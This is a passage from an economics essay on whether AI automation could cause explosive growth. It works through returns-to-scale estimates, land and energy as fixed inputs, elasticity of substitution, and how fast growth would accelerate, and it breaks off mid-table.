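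The argument is hard to refute because, whenever a copy produces less than the original, its defenders can point to something that wasn't copied, such as the location or the founder's judgement. For the same reason, we can't use it to work out which inputs people will be able to copy. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this and give empty space as an example. If space became a valuable resource, the speed of light might limit how fast people could get more of it, however much they invested. They conclude that theory alone cannot determine the value of d.

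### Estimates for US industries

Erdil and Besiroglu cite two studies to support their remark that 0.68 is far below measured returns. The older one, *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production* (Basu and Fernald, 1997), finds roughly constant returns in a typical American industry, meaning a broad group of firms such as all chemical producers.

The method compares growth rates:

output growth = γ × input growth + growth from better technology

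Input growth is the average growth of labour, capital and purchased materials, weighted by each input's share of costs. The coefficient γ measures the returns to all inputs together. Basu and Fernald's *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production* (1995), an earlier version of the paper, reports signs of increasing returns only among manufacturers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery.

Basu and Fernald's estimates rise when they combine industries into larger groups. They attribute this to differences between industries rather than to increasing returns in the economy as a whole. Suppose an economy has 100 units of input, half of them in durable goods, where each unit makes $1.20 of output, and half elsewhere, where each makes $1.00. Total output is $110. In a boom, firms add two more units, both in durable goods. Inputs rise by 2% and output by 2.18%, so γ appears to be 1.09, even though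 returns are constant in both industries.

Basu and Fernald's *Aggregate Productivity and the Productivity of Aggregates* (1995) separates out shifts of this kind in the US data, and almost all the evidence for increasing returns then disappears. This is the right correction here because an economy that expands all its inputs in proportion gains nothing from moving them into better industries.

Profits provide a check that doesn't require tracking how inputs and output move together. Basu and Fernald use the identity

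γ = markup × (1 − profit share of revenue)

where the markup is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. If γ were 0.68 and profits were close to zero, the markup would also be about 0.68, so firms would be selling their last units for a third less than those units cost to make. No sensible firm does that for long. With a markup of at least 1, a γ of 0.68 would require profits of at least 32% of revenue, after paying for all capital. The same reasoning leads Gorodnichenko, in *Using Firm Optimization to Evaluate and Estimate Returns to Scale*, to recommend the profit share as a test of whether an estimate is believable.

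Ahmad, Fernald and Khan's update, *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production, Redux*, covers 30 more recent years, uses two separate datasets, and again finds constant or slightly decreasing returns. Combining this result with the profit rate, they get an average markup of about 12%, below the 15–40% in other recent work. Markups at the high end of that range would require strongly increasing returns, for which they see no evidence in the aggregate data.

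### Estimates for individual firms

Erdil and Besiroglu's other source is an early paper by two British economists, Kariel and Savagar, who have since produced new estimates. *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (Kariel and Savagar, 2024) uses a compulsory government survey of about 50,000 UK firms a year from 1997 to 2021. The firms employ 11 million people and produce about two thirds of the country's value added. For each industry, Kariel and Savagar separately estimate the percentage rise in output from 1% more labour, 1% more capital and 1% more materials, then add the three figures.

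Of the 62 industries, 45 have returns between 0.90 and 1.10. The lowest figure is 0.905, for employment agencies. The highest is 1.99, for tobacco, but it is based on only 106 observations and has a very large margin of error. The next highest is 1.24. Kariel and Savagar also find that returns rose over the period. They calculate that this rise would have raised UK productivity by about 20% between 2000 and 2019 if markups had stayed constant, but markups also rose and offset most of the gain.

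*Returns to scale* (McAdam, Meinen and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest recent study. It uses 2008–2018 company accounts from Belgium, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain, covering around 400,000 firms a year with at least ten employees. Across 373 narrowly defined industries, returns to scale average 0.98 and range from 0.74 to 1.18. They are statistically indistinguishable from constant in 58% of industries, decreasing in 32% and increasing in 10%. Returns tend to be higher in manufacturing than in services, with averages of 0.92 in hotels and restaurants and 0.91 in administrative services.

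Large firms seem to have higher returns to scale than small ones. Hubmer, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable versus Productive Technologies*, find this within industries in Canadian and US data. This pattern would also explain why the European average rises from 0.98 to 1.03 when McAdam and colleagues weight firms by output.

| Study | Coverage | Returns to all inputs (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and Fernald | US industries | About 1 |
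| Ahmad and colleagues | US industries, 30 recent years | 1 or slightly less |
| Kariel and Savagar | UK firms, 1997–2021 | 0.90–1.10 in 45 of 62 industries |
| McAdam and colleagues | Firms in five euro-area countries, 2008–2018 | 0.98 on average; industries from 0.74 to 1.18 |
| McAdam and colleagues, allowing for market power | Same | Industries from 0.98 to 1.08 |

### How the estimates could be wrong

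A firm that discovers a better process gets more output from the same inputs. It also becomes more profitable, so it hires more people and buys more machines. Anyone who compares only its output and inputs will then attribute gains from the process to the inputs and overestimate γ.

Kariel and Savagar, and McAdam and colleagues, both deal with this using a method by Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers. Firms can change their purchases of materials quickly, so the share of revenue they spend on materials indicates how much output rises when they use more. The method subtracts the contribution of materials, then relies on the assumption that firms choose capital and labour in advance, so an unexpected change in this year's productivity can't have influenced those choices.

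Varying utilisation also makes returns look too high. When orders rise by 3%, a factory might hire only 2% more people, buy 2% more machines and run everything a little harder. Dividing 3% by 2% gives a γ of 1.5, even though the effective use of inputs rose as much as output did. This bias mattered a good deal in older US studies, which relied on booms and recessions to estimate returns. McAdam and colleagues cite evidence that US utilisation has followed the business cycle less closely since the mid-1980s.

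Market power usually has the opposite effect. Most surveys record a firm's revenue, not its output. Suppose a firm doubles its inputs and its output, but has to cut its price to sell the extra goods. Its revenue will less than double, so it will appear to have decreasing returns. If 1% more output lowers the price by 0.2%, a firm with constant returns will seem to have a γ of about 0.8.

McAdam and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis, this time estimating markups and returns jointly. The range of estimated returns narrowed to 0.98–1.08, and the share of industries with decreasing returns fell from 32% to 3%. They consider this version more realistic. It suggests that many of the low figures reflect prices rather than production.

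Some of the remaining decreasing returns may also be irrelevant to an automated economy. Kariel and Savagar note that economists sometimes interpret γ as a measure of how much one manager can supervise. If a firm gets less efficient as it grows because its founder can't supervise everything, new firms with their own managers can still expand the economy's output. If AI could do the managing, people could copy the manager along with everything else.

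### What happens when every firm expands at once

The γ in these studies counts materials as an input, and materials are mostly the output of other firms. When every firm expands, small shortfalls in each one therefore compound. Suppose labour and capital rise by 1% everywhere, output rises by x%, and so does the supply of materials. If materials make up half of all inputs, roughly their share of revenue in the UK data, then

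x = γ × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x), so x = 0.5γ / (1 − 0.5γ)

With γ at 0.98, x is 0.96. With γ at 0.90, it is only 0.82. The numbers in firm studies are therefore not directly comparable with the threshold, and the conversion makes the margin smaller:

| Threshold for d | Equivalent γ in a firm study |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 |

The measured averages are still comfortably above all three. A few European industries in the baseline estimates are not. The lowest is a branch of personnel services, at 0.74, but what matters is the economy as a whole.

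Land is a much bigger difficulty. A firm can double in size by renting a second site and buying twice as much electricity at the going price, but the whole economy can't add land this way, because a site that one firm takes is lost to another. Suppose land has an exponent of 0.3 in a Cobb-Douglas production function and the other inputs have exponents that add up to 0.7. A firm that doubles every input, including land, doubles its output, while an economy that doubles every input except land produces only 62% more. A study of firms in that economy would report a γ of 1, although d is 0.7.

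Estimates of γ can include land's contribution even when the data leave land out. Kariel and Savagar calculate each firm's capital from its investment in buildings, vehicles and other equipment, and don't include land separately. If firms with twice as many workers typically occupy twice as much land, the analysis attributes land's contribution to labour and capital, and γ still comes out near 1. Estimates for whole industries have the same weakness, because one industry can take land from another.

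The firm studies also leave out some of the sectors where fixed inputs probably matter most. Both exclude agriculture, and McAdam and colleagues exclude real estate and utilities as well.

An economy-wide estimate avoids the problem in principle, because the amount of land in a country hardly changes. *Aggregate Output, Capital, and Labor in the Post-War U.S. Economy* (Levy, 1990) finds slightly increasing returns to capital and labour together. Taken literally, that would put d above 1 for an economy with automated labour. But technology, capital and labour all grew over the same decades, and their effects are hard to separate using a single national series. Attributing even a little of the effect of technological progress to capital and labour would make the estimate of d too high.

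Expansion can also bring gains from having more firms grouped together, for example when a larger market can support more specialised suppliers. Kariel and Savagar distinguish these gains from returns inside a firm. The gains would raise d, but studies of individual firms don't capture them, just as they don't capture the crowding of land.

Erdil and Besiroglu roughly quantify their doubt that present-day estimates apply to an automated economy. Growth has accelerated about 30-fold since the agricultural era and has run into one major bottleneck, population. From that record alone, they calculate a 40% chance that a new bottleneck would appear before growth accelerates another tenfold. They settle on a lower probability, between 10% and 33%, that fixed inputs would prevent explosive growth, partly because measured returns are so far above 0.68. Those measurements support the lower probability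 less than they seem to, because firm studies would give figures near 1 whether land's exponent was 0.03 or 0.3.

### What fixed inputs earn

Income shares distinguish those two cases. With constant returns to all inputs and competitive markets, fixed inputs together earn a share 1 − d of income, because firms rent land until the last acre adds only as much to revenue as it costs to rent.

An input's income share measures its importance only if firms pay for the input and can freely choose how much to use. Clean air and river water may be essential to a factory that gets them free, so their income share understates their importance. Market power also makes shares too low, because firms that charge a markup stop renting land while more of it would still add output worth more than the rent. Multiplying the share by one plus the markup corrects for this, so with a 12% markup, a land share of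 5% would become 5.6%. Spending on oil, by contrast, overstates the importance of the oil field, because much of it pays for rigs and crews. Only the remainder is income from a fixed input. Even a perfect measure would describe only today's economy, and the share could change as machines multiply.

Besides natural resources, whose share Trammell and Korinek put below 5%, fixed inputs include the land under homes, shops and factories. Income from this land is harder to isolate, because rents and profits usually combine it with income from the buildings. But we can set a ceiling for the United States using figures from earlier in this discussion. Labour earns about 65% of income, leaving 35% for everything else. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output. If it wears out at an average of 4% a year, replacing it takes 14% of output, which leaves 21% for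 land, natural resources, profits and the return to investors. If investors also earn 4% a year on their capital, they receive another 14%, leaving 7% for land, natural resources and profits.

| Assumption | Share of fixed inputs | d | d minus 0.60 | d minus 0.68 | d minus 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural resources earn 5% and other land earns nothing | 5% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Investors earn 4% on capital; fixed inputs earn all the rest | 7% | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
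| Investors earn nothing on capital | 21% | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Fixed inputs earn all income except wages | 35% | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

The table assumes that AI does all labour. The 4% rates are round numbers, and the real return on capital may well be higher, which would leave even less for land. The third row is already an extreme case, since people would be unlikely to build machines that earned them no profit, yet d still exceeds all three thresholds. For d to fall below 0.68, conditions would have to be close to those in the bottom row, where machines and buildings earn no income, not even enough to replace them.

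The ceiling is less certain for the world as a whole. Countries trade oil and metals, so the global share is the one that matters for these inputs, and a low share in one importing country would be misleading. If labour earned only 55% of world income and capital were as large relative to output as in the United States, the ceilings in the last three rows would rise to 17%, 31% and 45%, and d would be 0.83, 0.69 and 0.55. The second value of d, 0.69, barely exceeds 0.68, but it again assumes that investors earn nothing. All these ceilings also count profits as income from land, which makes d look lower than it is.

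The firm studies and the income shares measure different things, so it makes sense to combine them. The European average of 0.98 falls to 0.96 after allowing for materials. Subtracting 0.05 to 0.07 for fixed inputs gives a d of about 0.9. That is below the value of 1 from the replication argument but well above 0.75, the highest of the three thresholds.

### Labour counts only if AI can replace it

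A d of about 0.9 applies only once AI can do people's work, because the firm studies count labour among the inputs that expand. In today's economy, if natural resources account for 5 of the 35 percentage points of income that don't go to labour, d is at most 0.30. So measured returns of 0.98 are not evidence that growth should already be accelerating.

If AI already does all the research and tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, d passes 0.60 during the transition once AI has taken over 46% of the human work in production, 0.68 at 58% and 0.75 at 69%. In the earlier calculation, which ignored natural resources, d passed 0.68 when AI had taken over only about half of that work, so even a small share of fixed inputs noticeably delays the crossing.

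Some work might stay with people even if machines could do it. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would value 5–10% of present economic tasks only if humans did them. If such tasks continued to account for 10% of all income, and natural resources for another 5%, d would be 0.85. It would fall to 0.68 only if human-only work continued to account for 27% of income, about two fifths of labour's current share.

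## When fixed inputs are hard to replace

The estimate that d is about 0.9 applies to an automated economy at its start, when land and natural resources still earn 5–7% of income. The value of d stays there only if that share remains the same however many machines and AI workers people add. If land or energy is hard to replace, its share rises as everything else becomes plentiful, and d falls. Growth could then accelerate at first but later stop accelerating, even if returns to research don't change.

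### How d depends on the ratio of inputs

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If land becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, firms use σ% less land per machine. In the Cobb-Douglas form σ is 1, so the lower quantity cancels the higher price and land's share of income stays constant. When σ is below 1, firms can't cut back that much, so land's share grows as land becomes scarcer relative to machines.

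The constant-elasticity production function allows any value of σ:

Y = A · [(1 − s) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + s · W^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here X is the quantity of accumulable inputs, W is the quantity of the fixed input, and s is the fixed input's initial share of income. X and W both start at 1, and doubling both doubles output.

Differentiating the equation shows that d, the returns to scale on X, equals the first term in the square brackets divided by the sum of both terms. If x stands for the ratio X/W, this simplifies to

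d = 1 / (1 + (s/(1 − s)) · x^((1−σ)/σ))

At the start x is 1 and d is 1 − s, as in the Cobb-Douglas case. How d changes as x grows depends on the exponent (1−σ)/σ. If σ is 1, the exponent is zero and d stays constant. If σ is above 1, the exponent is negative and d rises towards 1. If σ is below 1, d falls towards zero. In this last case, according to Trammell and Korinek, the fixed input's share of income approaches 100%, and the input eventually limits output even if machines can do all the work.

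### A fixed input that starts with a 5% share

Suppose land earns 5% of income at first and σ is 0.5. The exponent is then 1, so the ratio of land's income to all other income rises in proportion to x. The ratio starts at 5/95, or 0.053. When d has fallen to 0.68, land earns 32% of income and the ratio is 32/68, or 0.47. That is 8.9 times its starting value, so d reaches the threshold once accumulable inputs have grown about ninefold.

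Before any productivity gains, the growth factor of output up to that point is the factor by which land's share has risen, raised to the power σ/(1−σ). With σ at 0.5 the power is 1, so output is 32/5, or 6.4, times its starting level.

| σ | Rise in accumulable inputs when d reaches 0.68 | Output at that point | Limit on output from accumulation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.6-fold |
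| 0.5 | 8.9-fold | 6.4-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.8 | 6,400-fold | 1,700-fold | 160,000-fold |
| 1 | never reaches 0.68 | – | none |

The result is extremely sensitive to σ. At 0.8, the fixed input has practically no effect on any growth that people now alive would see, while at 0.3 it ends the acceleration before output triples. The exact threshold matters far less. With σ at 0.5, d reaches 0.75 after a 6.3-fold rise in inputs and 0.60 after a 12.7-fold rise.

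Better technology would raise output further. In this equation A doesn't affect d, because it multiplies the contribution of land as much as that of machines. If research had time to deliver its full 0.32% of extra productivity for each 1% of extra output, output would be about 15 times its starting level when d reached 0.68, instead of 6.4 times. (The condition r + d > 1 assumes a constant d, so it shows only roughly when acceleration would end if d were falling.)

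Land and energy also have some room to expand before they are fixed. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They also calculate that sunlight delivers about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, while Trammell and Korinek put that ratio above 5,000. The ninefold figure applies only from the point at which people can't get more of the fixed input. If built-up land could first expand 67-fold, to cover all the habitable land, accumulable inputs could grow about 600-fold before d fell to 0.68 in the example with σ at 0.5. People wouldn't want to build on every farm and forest, though, and a new city in a desert is a poor substitute for a site in London.

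### Tasks that resist automation

The same mathematics applies to human labour if people continue to do some of the work. Economists have studied this case much more closely than the land case. They treat production as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by a fixed number of people, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1.

In the model by Aghion and colleagues, automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, but accumulating more capital lowers it, because the goods that machines make become so cheap that people spend less on them in total. This second effect is a form of Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy while services with slow productivity growth expand.

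Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet growth settles at 2% and labour still earns about two thirds of income.

Benjamin Jones applied this reasoning to Davidson's forecast in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* (2021). In 2018 an Illinois farmer used a single combine to harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Such progress made food cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of US output to a couple of percent. Even very large further gains in farming would therefore now add little to total output.

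Benjamin Jones also doubts that automating a task is enough. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but having more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and might increase congestion. Faster travel would require new kinds of vehicle, so invention becomes the limit, and it needs experiments that may take years. Davidson replied that output could still rise enormously without new kinds of goods. World output per person is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume over $1 million, so raising everyone to that level would be a 100-fold increase. Jones answered that poor countries lag mostly because of bad government and conflict, and that nobody had explained how AI would fix those. His objection is fair for a forecast of the whole world but weaker for the United States, where most people would also like to live as the rich do.

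### How much would partial automation achieve?

The two also disagreed about a calculation. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones said that income per person would rise by only 50%, while Davidson got a fourfold increase. They were using different values of σ. If the automated tasks previously earned a share s of income, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

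(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s at a half, Davidson's σ of two thirds gives 4. Jones's answer corresponds to a σ of about 0.37.

Charles Jones and Tonetti use this formula with a σ of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so an infinite supply of it would raise output by less than 1%. They estimate that work people can do on a computer accounts for a third of output. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18%.

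The 18% gain is too low beyond the very short run, because it is calculated with the displaced workers idle. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and were equally good at them, the number of people doing those tasks would double. With the same capital stock and σ still at 0.3, the gain would be about 48%.

Erdil and Besiroglu let all inputs move to the tasks that remain, and therefore find much larger effects. In their example, where σ is 0.5 and machines take over 90% of tasks, output rises 100-fold, compared with tenfold without the reallocation. They accept that a σ of about one third, with a quarter of tasks left to people, could plausibly prevent explosive growth. By their formula, output would still rise eightfold, but the increase could easily take several decades.

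### Jones and Tonetti's growth paths

Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast automation has proceeded. They used an AI research tool from OpenAI to list the essential tasks in several US industries and estimate how many of them machines did in each decade. Across private business, the automated share of tasks rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

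They then calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping when σ is low, so most growth has come from using machines for more tasks.

These figures depend heavily on the AI tool's judgements. Jones and Tonetti report that if the true rate of automation was half as high, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency, but this wouldn't reveal an error the tool makes every time.

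To project the future, they combine this history with research returns of one third, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.32. In their model, ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly, and machines take over a task once they become cheaper than people. In one calibration, AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private sector, and in the other, every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has.

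Their draft of March 2026 gives these results:

- **AI continues past patterns.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.
- **Every industry resembles computers.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

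The second path is faster in more recent versions. Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth on this path rising as high as 13%, under the heading "Moore's Law Everywhere". The first path barely changed, with growth rising from 2% to 3%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, dates the 13% to 2040 and reports that the paper now sets σ to 0.2. Lowering σ alone would slow growth, so other parts of the calibration must have changed too.

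The slow path is closer to accelerating growth than it looks. In the central case, where the automated share approaches 100% without ever reaching it, growth accelerates without limit if a measure of total feedback exceeds 1, much as with r + d. In the March draft, this measure is 0.95 for the first calibration and 2.06 for the second. Even at 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19% a year if population grows by 1% a year, though this takes a very long time. Under the first calibration, it also makes no visible difference for about 75 years whether some tasks stay with people forever, so we could infer little from slow growth over the coming decades about the outcome after full automation.

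### Do the last tasks hold growth back or speed it up?

Low substitutability delays the gains from automation, but it also makes the last steps more valuable. In the formula above, with σ at 0.5 and no reallocation of workers, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, and so does going from 95% to 97.5%. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that automating a constant number of tasks each year would bring slow growth at first and extremely fast growth at the end. If full automation is possible, they find it hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth.

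Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines have taken over the last human tasks. The disagreement is about when, or whether, machines will take them over. Jones and Tonetti think some work is likely to stay with people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a dementia patient through a confused night. In a recent KQED podcast episode, *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, Benjamin Jones goes further and argues that automation never takes over everything.

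Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. After that, σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter, and the remaining limits would be things like energy. Bayesian Investor also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti treat ideas as a single stock that improves every task at a set rate. Coey argues that, in practice, firms would direct research at whatever was holding production back. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a separate kind of labour that people could accumulate.

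The point about directed research is weaker than it sounds, because the historical rate of automation already includes firms' efforts to automate whatever people still did. Labour has earned around two thirds of US income since 1950, so firms have always had a strong incentive to do this. According to Jones and Tonetti, the rate has even slowed slightly since 2000. Omitting digital workers is a more serious problem. If AI systems can learn new tasks in general, automation need not proceed one task at a time at the historical pace. But the data behind the growth model can neither support nor rule out this prediction about AI.

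Weak links among human tasks would limit growth mainly before full automation. Land and energy would limit growth afterwards, and further automation would not remove those limits.

### Can technology make better use of land?

Technology can make up for a shortage of land without creating any more of it. A new variety of wheat that doubles the yield has the same effect on the harvest as twice as many fields. In the equation, this raises the effective quantity of W, and so lowers x and raises d. (Building upwards is different. It replaces land with steel and concrete, so σ already includes it.)

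To keep d constant, the effective quantity of land would have to grow as fast as accumulable inputs. If research on land gets a fixed share of output, the returns to that research must be at least 1. For crop yields, the estimates from Bloom and colleagues' data are only 0.14 to 0.27. With returns of 0.2 and σ at 0.5, accumulable inputs could grow about 14-fold before d fell to 0.68, compared with ninefold if land didn't improve. Better use of land therefore delays the fall in d but doesn't prevent it, unless research on land has much higher returns than it has had in farming.

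History looks more encouraging than this calculation. Agriculture has fallen from half of US output to a couple of percent, so income from farmland is now a tiny part of the total, even though capital and labour have multiplied many times over. Benjamin Jones uses this fall to show that abundant goods stop contributing to growth, but it also shows that an input can be essential and fixed without holding back the rest of the economy.

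Farmland has lost importance partly because people don't eat ten times as much when they become ten times richer. An automated economy might not have that advantage, because demand for computing power and electricity could keep rising with output. Land under cities also hasn't lost importance the way farmland has.

### What is known about σ?

Most of the evidence concerns capital and labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke that finds a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy. Jones and Tonetti cite other estimates:

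| Study of capital and labour | σ |
|---|---|
| Knoblach and colleagues | 0.45–0.87 |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5–0.7 |
| Young | 0.4–0.5 |
| Gechert and colleagues (average of many studies) | 0.3 |

Nearly all of these estimates are well below 1, which is why economists take bottlenecks seriously. But they don't apply to land, because each elasticity describes one particular pair of inputs. We can't infer how well a taller building replaces a larger plot from how hard it is to replace a cook with an oven. AI would also change the elasticity between capital and labour. That change makes labour accumulable, so estimates made before it don't apply to the economy afterwards.

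Even if these values of σ did carry over, they would settle very little, because they give such different results. If a fixed input's share starts at 5%, d falls to 0.68 after a sixfold rise in accumulable inputs when σ is 0.45, but only after a rise of more than two million-fold when σ is 0.87.

The estimates measure substitution between capital and labour, which includes firms handing tasks over to machines when wages rise, so they don't directly measure substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between tasks must be harder than the estimates imply, so they choose an elasticity of 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the 0.45–0.87 range directly to tasks. If Jones and Tonetti are right, the 100-fold gain in Erdil and Besiroglu's example should be about 27-fold.

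Jones and Tonetti point to computers as further evidence that σ is low. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) includes Charles Jones's example that a desktop machine today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. An input's share of income falls like this when the input becomes plentiful and σ is below 1.

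However, the size of the fall suggests that σ is only slightly below 1. Benjamin Jones puts the improvement in computing per dollar at over 30% a year, which would mean about 700 times as much computing power in use after 25 years. If σ had been 0.3 and people had found no new uses for computers, computers' share of income would have practically vanished. The actual fall, from 4.3% to 3.0%, corresponds to a σ of about 0.95. New uses evidently made up for most of the difficulty of replacing other inputs with computing. So σ can be low for a fixed set of tasks but close to 1 once people have had time to reorganise production around whatever is cheap.

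There is less evidence on σ for land and natural resources. Trammell and Korinek don't estimate it but use the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, mainly because natural resources earn a small and steady share of income. They consider a higher value optimistic because it would mean that resources don't slow growth at all.

A steady resource share counts against a low σ. If US output grew by about 3% a year and TFP by 1.2%, capital and labour together grew by about 1.8% a year, or 3.7-fold between 1950 and 2023. With σ at 0.5 and a fixed supply of resources, the resource share would have risen from 2% in 1950 to 7% in 2023. But people also dug more mines, drilled more wells and learned to use fuel more efficiently, and any of these would have kept the share down even if σ were 0.5.

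An automated economy would have to make these adjustments much faster. Capital and labour took 73 years after 1950 to grow 3.7-fold. At 30% growth a year they would take five, and mines, power stations and more efficient machinery would have to keep up. Substitution is usually harder over short periods, so σ is probably lower during very fast growth than seven decades of slow change would imply.

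## How fast growth would change above and below the threshold

An economy with d at 0.7 is above the 0.68 threshold, so its growth accelerates, but it would take more than a thousand years to go from 3% growth to 30%. An economy with d at 0.6 is below the threshold, yet it could grow by more than 30% a year for a decade if it started fast enough. Whether growth becomes explosive therefore depends mainly on how fast the economy grows just after AI replaces labour, while the threshold determines only whether that rate then rises or falls.

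### How quickly growth accelerates

Above the threshold, the model's output becomes infinite at some date. Let τ be the time left until then, and suppose output is proportional to 1/τ^p. The number p follows from the equations for inputs and ideas:

1. The growth rate of output is p/τ.
2. Inputs are the sum of past investment, which is a share of output, so they are proportional to 1/τ^(p−1).
3. Ideas must also grow at a rate proportional to 1/τ. Since that rate depends on A^(−β) · Y^λ, A has to be proportional to 1/τ^((λp−1)/β).

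Putting the last two into the production equation gives p = (λp − 1)/β + d(p − 1), or

p = (1/β + d) / (r + d − 1)

The growth rate is therefore proportional to Y^(1/p), which is

Y^((r + d − 1)/(1/β + d))

The same exponent appears in Erdil and Besiroglu's proof, where it describes only a minimum growth rate. On the long-run path, it also describes actual growth.

For the growth rate to rise tenfold, output has to rise by a factor of 10^p. Going from 3% to 30% takes 30p years, and going from 10% to 30% takes 6.7p years. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the results are:

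| d | Rise in output for a tenfold rise in growth | Years from 3% to 30% | Years from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^4.1 | 120 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 10^5.5 | 165 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 10^9.2 | 275 | 61 |
| 0.7 | 10^45 | 1,360 | 300 |

Better research returns shorten these times, but they remain long. With d at 0.9, growth takes 105 years to rise from 3% to 30% if r is 0.5, and 230 years if r is 0.25. Duplication of research hardly affects the threshold, but it increases how much output has to grow. If λ is 0.5 and r stays at 0.32, output has to rise by a factor of 10^6.9 instead of 10^5.5.

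All these figures assume that an AI worker always costs the same amount of output. If AI workers got cheaper, growth could accelerate much faster.

### How much room is there on Earth?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow by about three orders of magnitude (1,000-fold) and built-up land by about two.

Erdil and Besiroglu's energy figures need correcting. They put the sunlight reaching the Earth at 4.4 × 10^16 watts. Multiplying the 1,361 watts per square metre above the atmosphere by the 1.27 × 10^14 square metres of the Earth's disc gives 1.7 × 10^17 watts, about four times as much. They put human energy use at 4 × 10^13 watts, about twice the 20 terawatts (2 × 10^13 watts) in Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. With both corrections, sunlight delivers nearly 9,000 times what people use, which fits their later estimate that people use about 0.01% of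 that sunlight.

People could capture only a small part of that sunlight, though. If solar panels covered all land, received 180 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, and turned a fifth of that into electricity, they would produce roughly 270 times present energy use.

Fusion or nuclear power would avoid the need for land but would add heat to the planet. If energy use rose 100-fold, the waste heat would be about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which would warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. So in practice energy use could probably grow by closer to two orders of magnitude than three, even though the raw ratio is nearly four.

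Using energy more efficiently would leave more room for growth. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea recorded in 2024, Besiroglu said that energy use per dollar of output had fallen by about 30% in 20 years, and thought a further tenfold or hundredfold improvement was plausible. At the past rate, a tenfold improvement would take about 130 years, so his view depends on an automated economy improving efficiency much faster.

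The next table shows how much the growth rate could rise before resource use reaches a given limit. It assumes, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, that resource use rises in proportion to output.

| d | Growth rate after a 100-fold rise in output | Growth rate after a 1,000-fold rise | Starting rate needed to reach 30% within a 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 times the starting rate | 5.4 times | 10% |
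| 0.9 | 2.3 times | 3.5 times | 13% |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 18% |
| 0.7 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 27% |

With d at 0.9, growth that started at 3% would reach only 7% by the time output had risen 100-fold. Exceeding the 0.68 threshold would therefore accelerate growth too slowly to make it explosive, unless automation had already raised growth to 10% or more.

If it had, there would be enough room for a fairly long period of very fast growth. At 30% a year, output takes 17.5 years to rise 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu say that land and energy would permit explosive growth if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. A 100-fold rise spread evenly over 20 years is 26% a year, so their upper limit is slightly too long for steady 30% growth, but an uneven path could include some years above 30%.

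### Growth from adding AI workers

Automation would raise growth immediately because people could suddenly buy the input that had been scarcest. Erdil and Besiroglu study this in their model without new ideas:

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

L is the number of workers, human or AI, K is all other capital, and A is constant. The exponents add up to 1, so returns are constant (d = 1) and growth is steady.

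People invest a share s of output, partly in AI workers at a price of c each and partly in other capital. Growth is fastest if 70% of investment goes to AI workers. The growth rate is then

g = A · s · c^(−0.7) · 0.7^0.7 · 0.3^0.3

if nothing wears out. To find A, Erdil and Besiroglu use US figures for 2019: $20 trillion of output, $70 trillion of capital and 180 million workers. Growth then exceeds 30% if

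c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

| Share of output invested | Highest price per AI worker for 30% growth |
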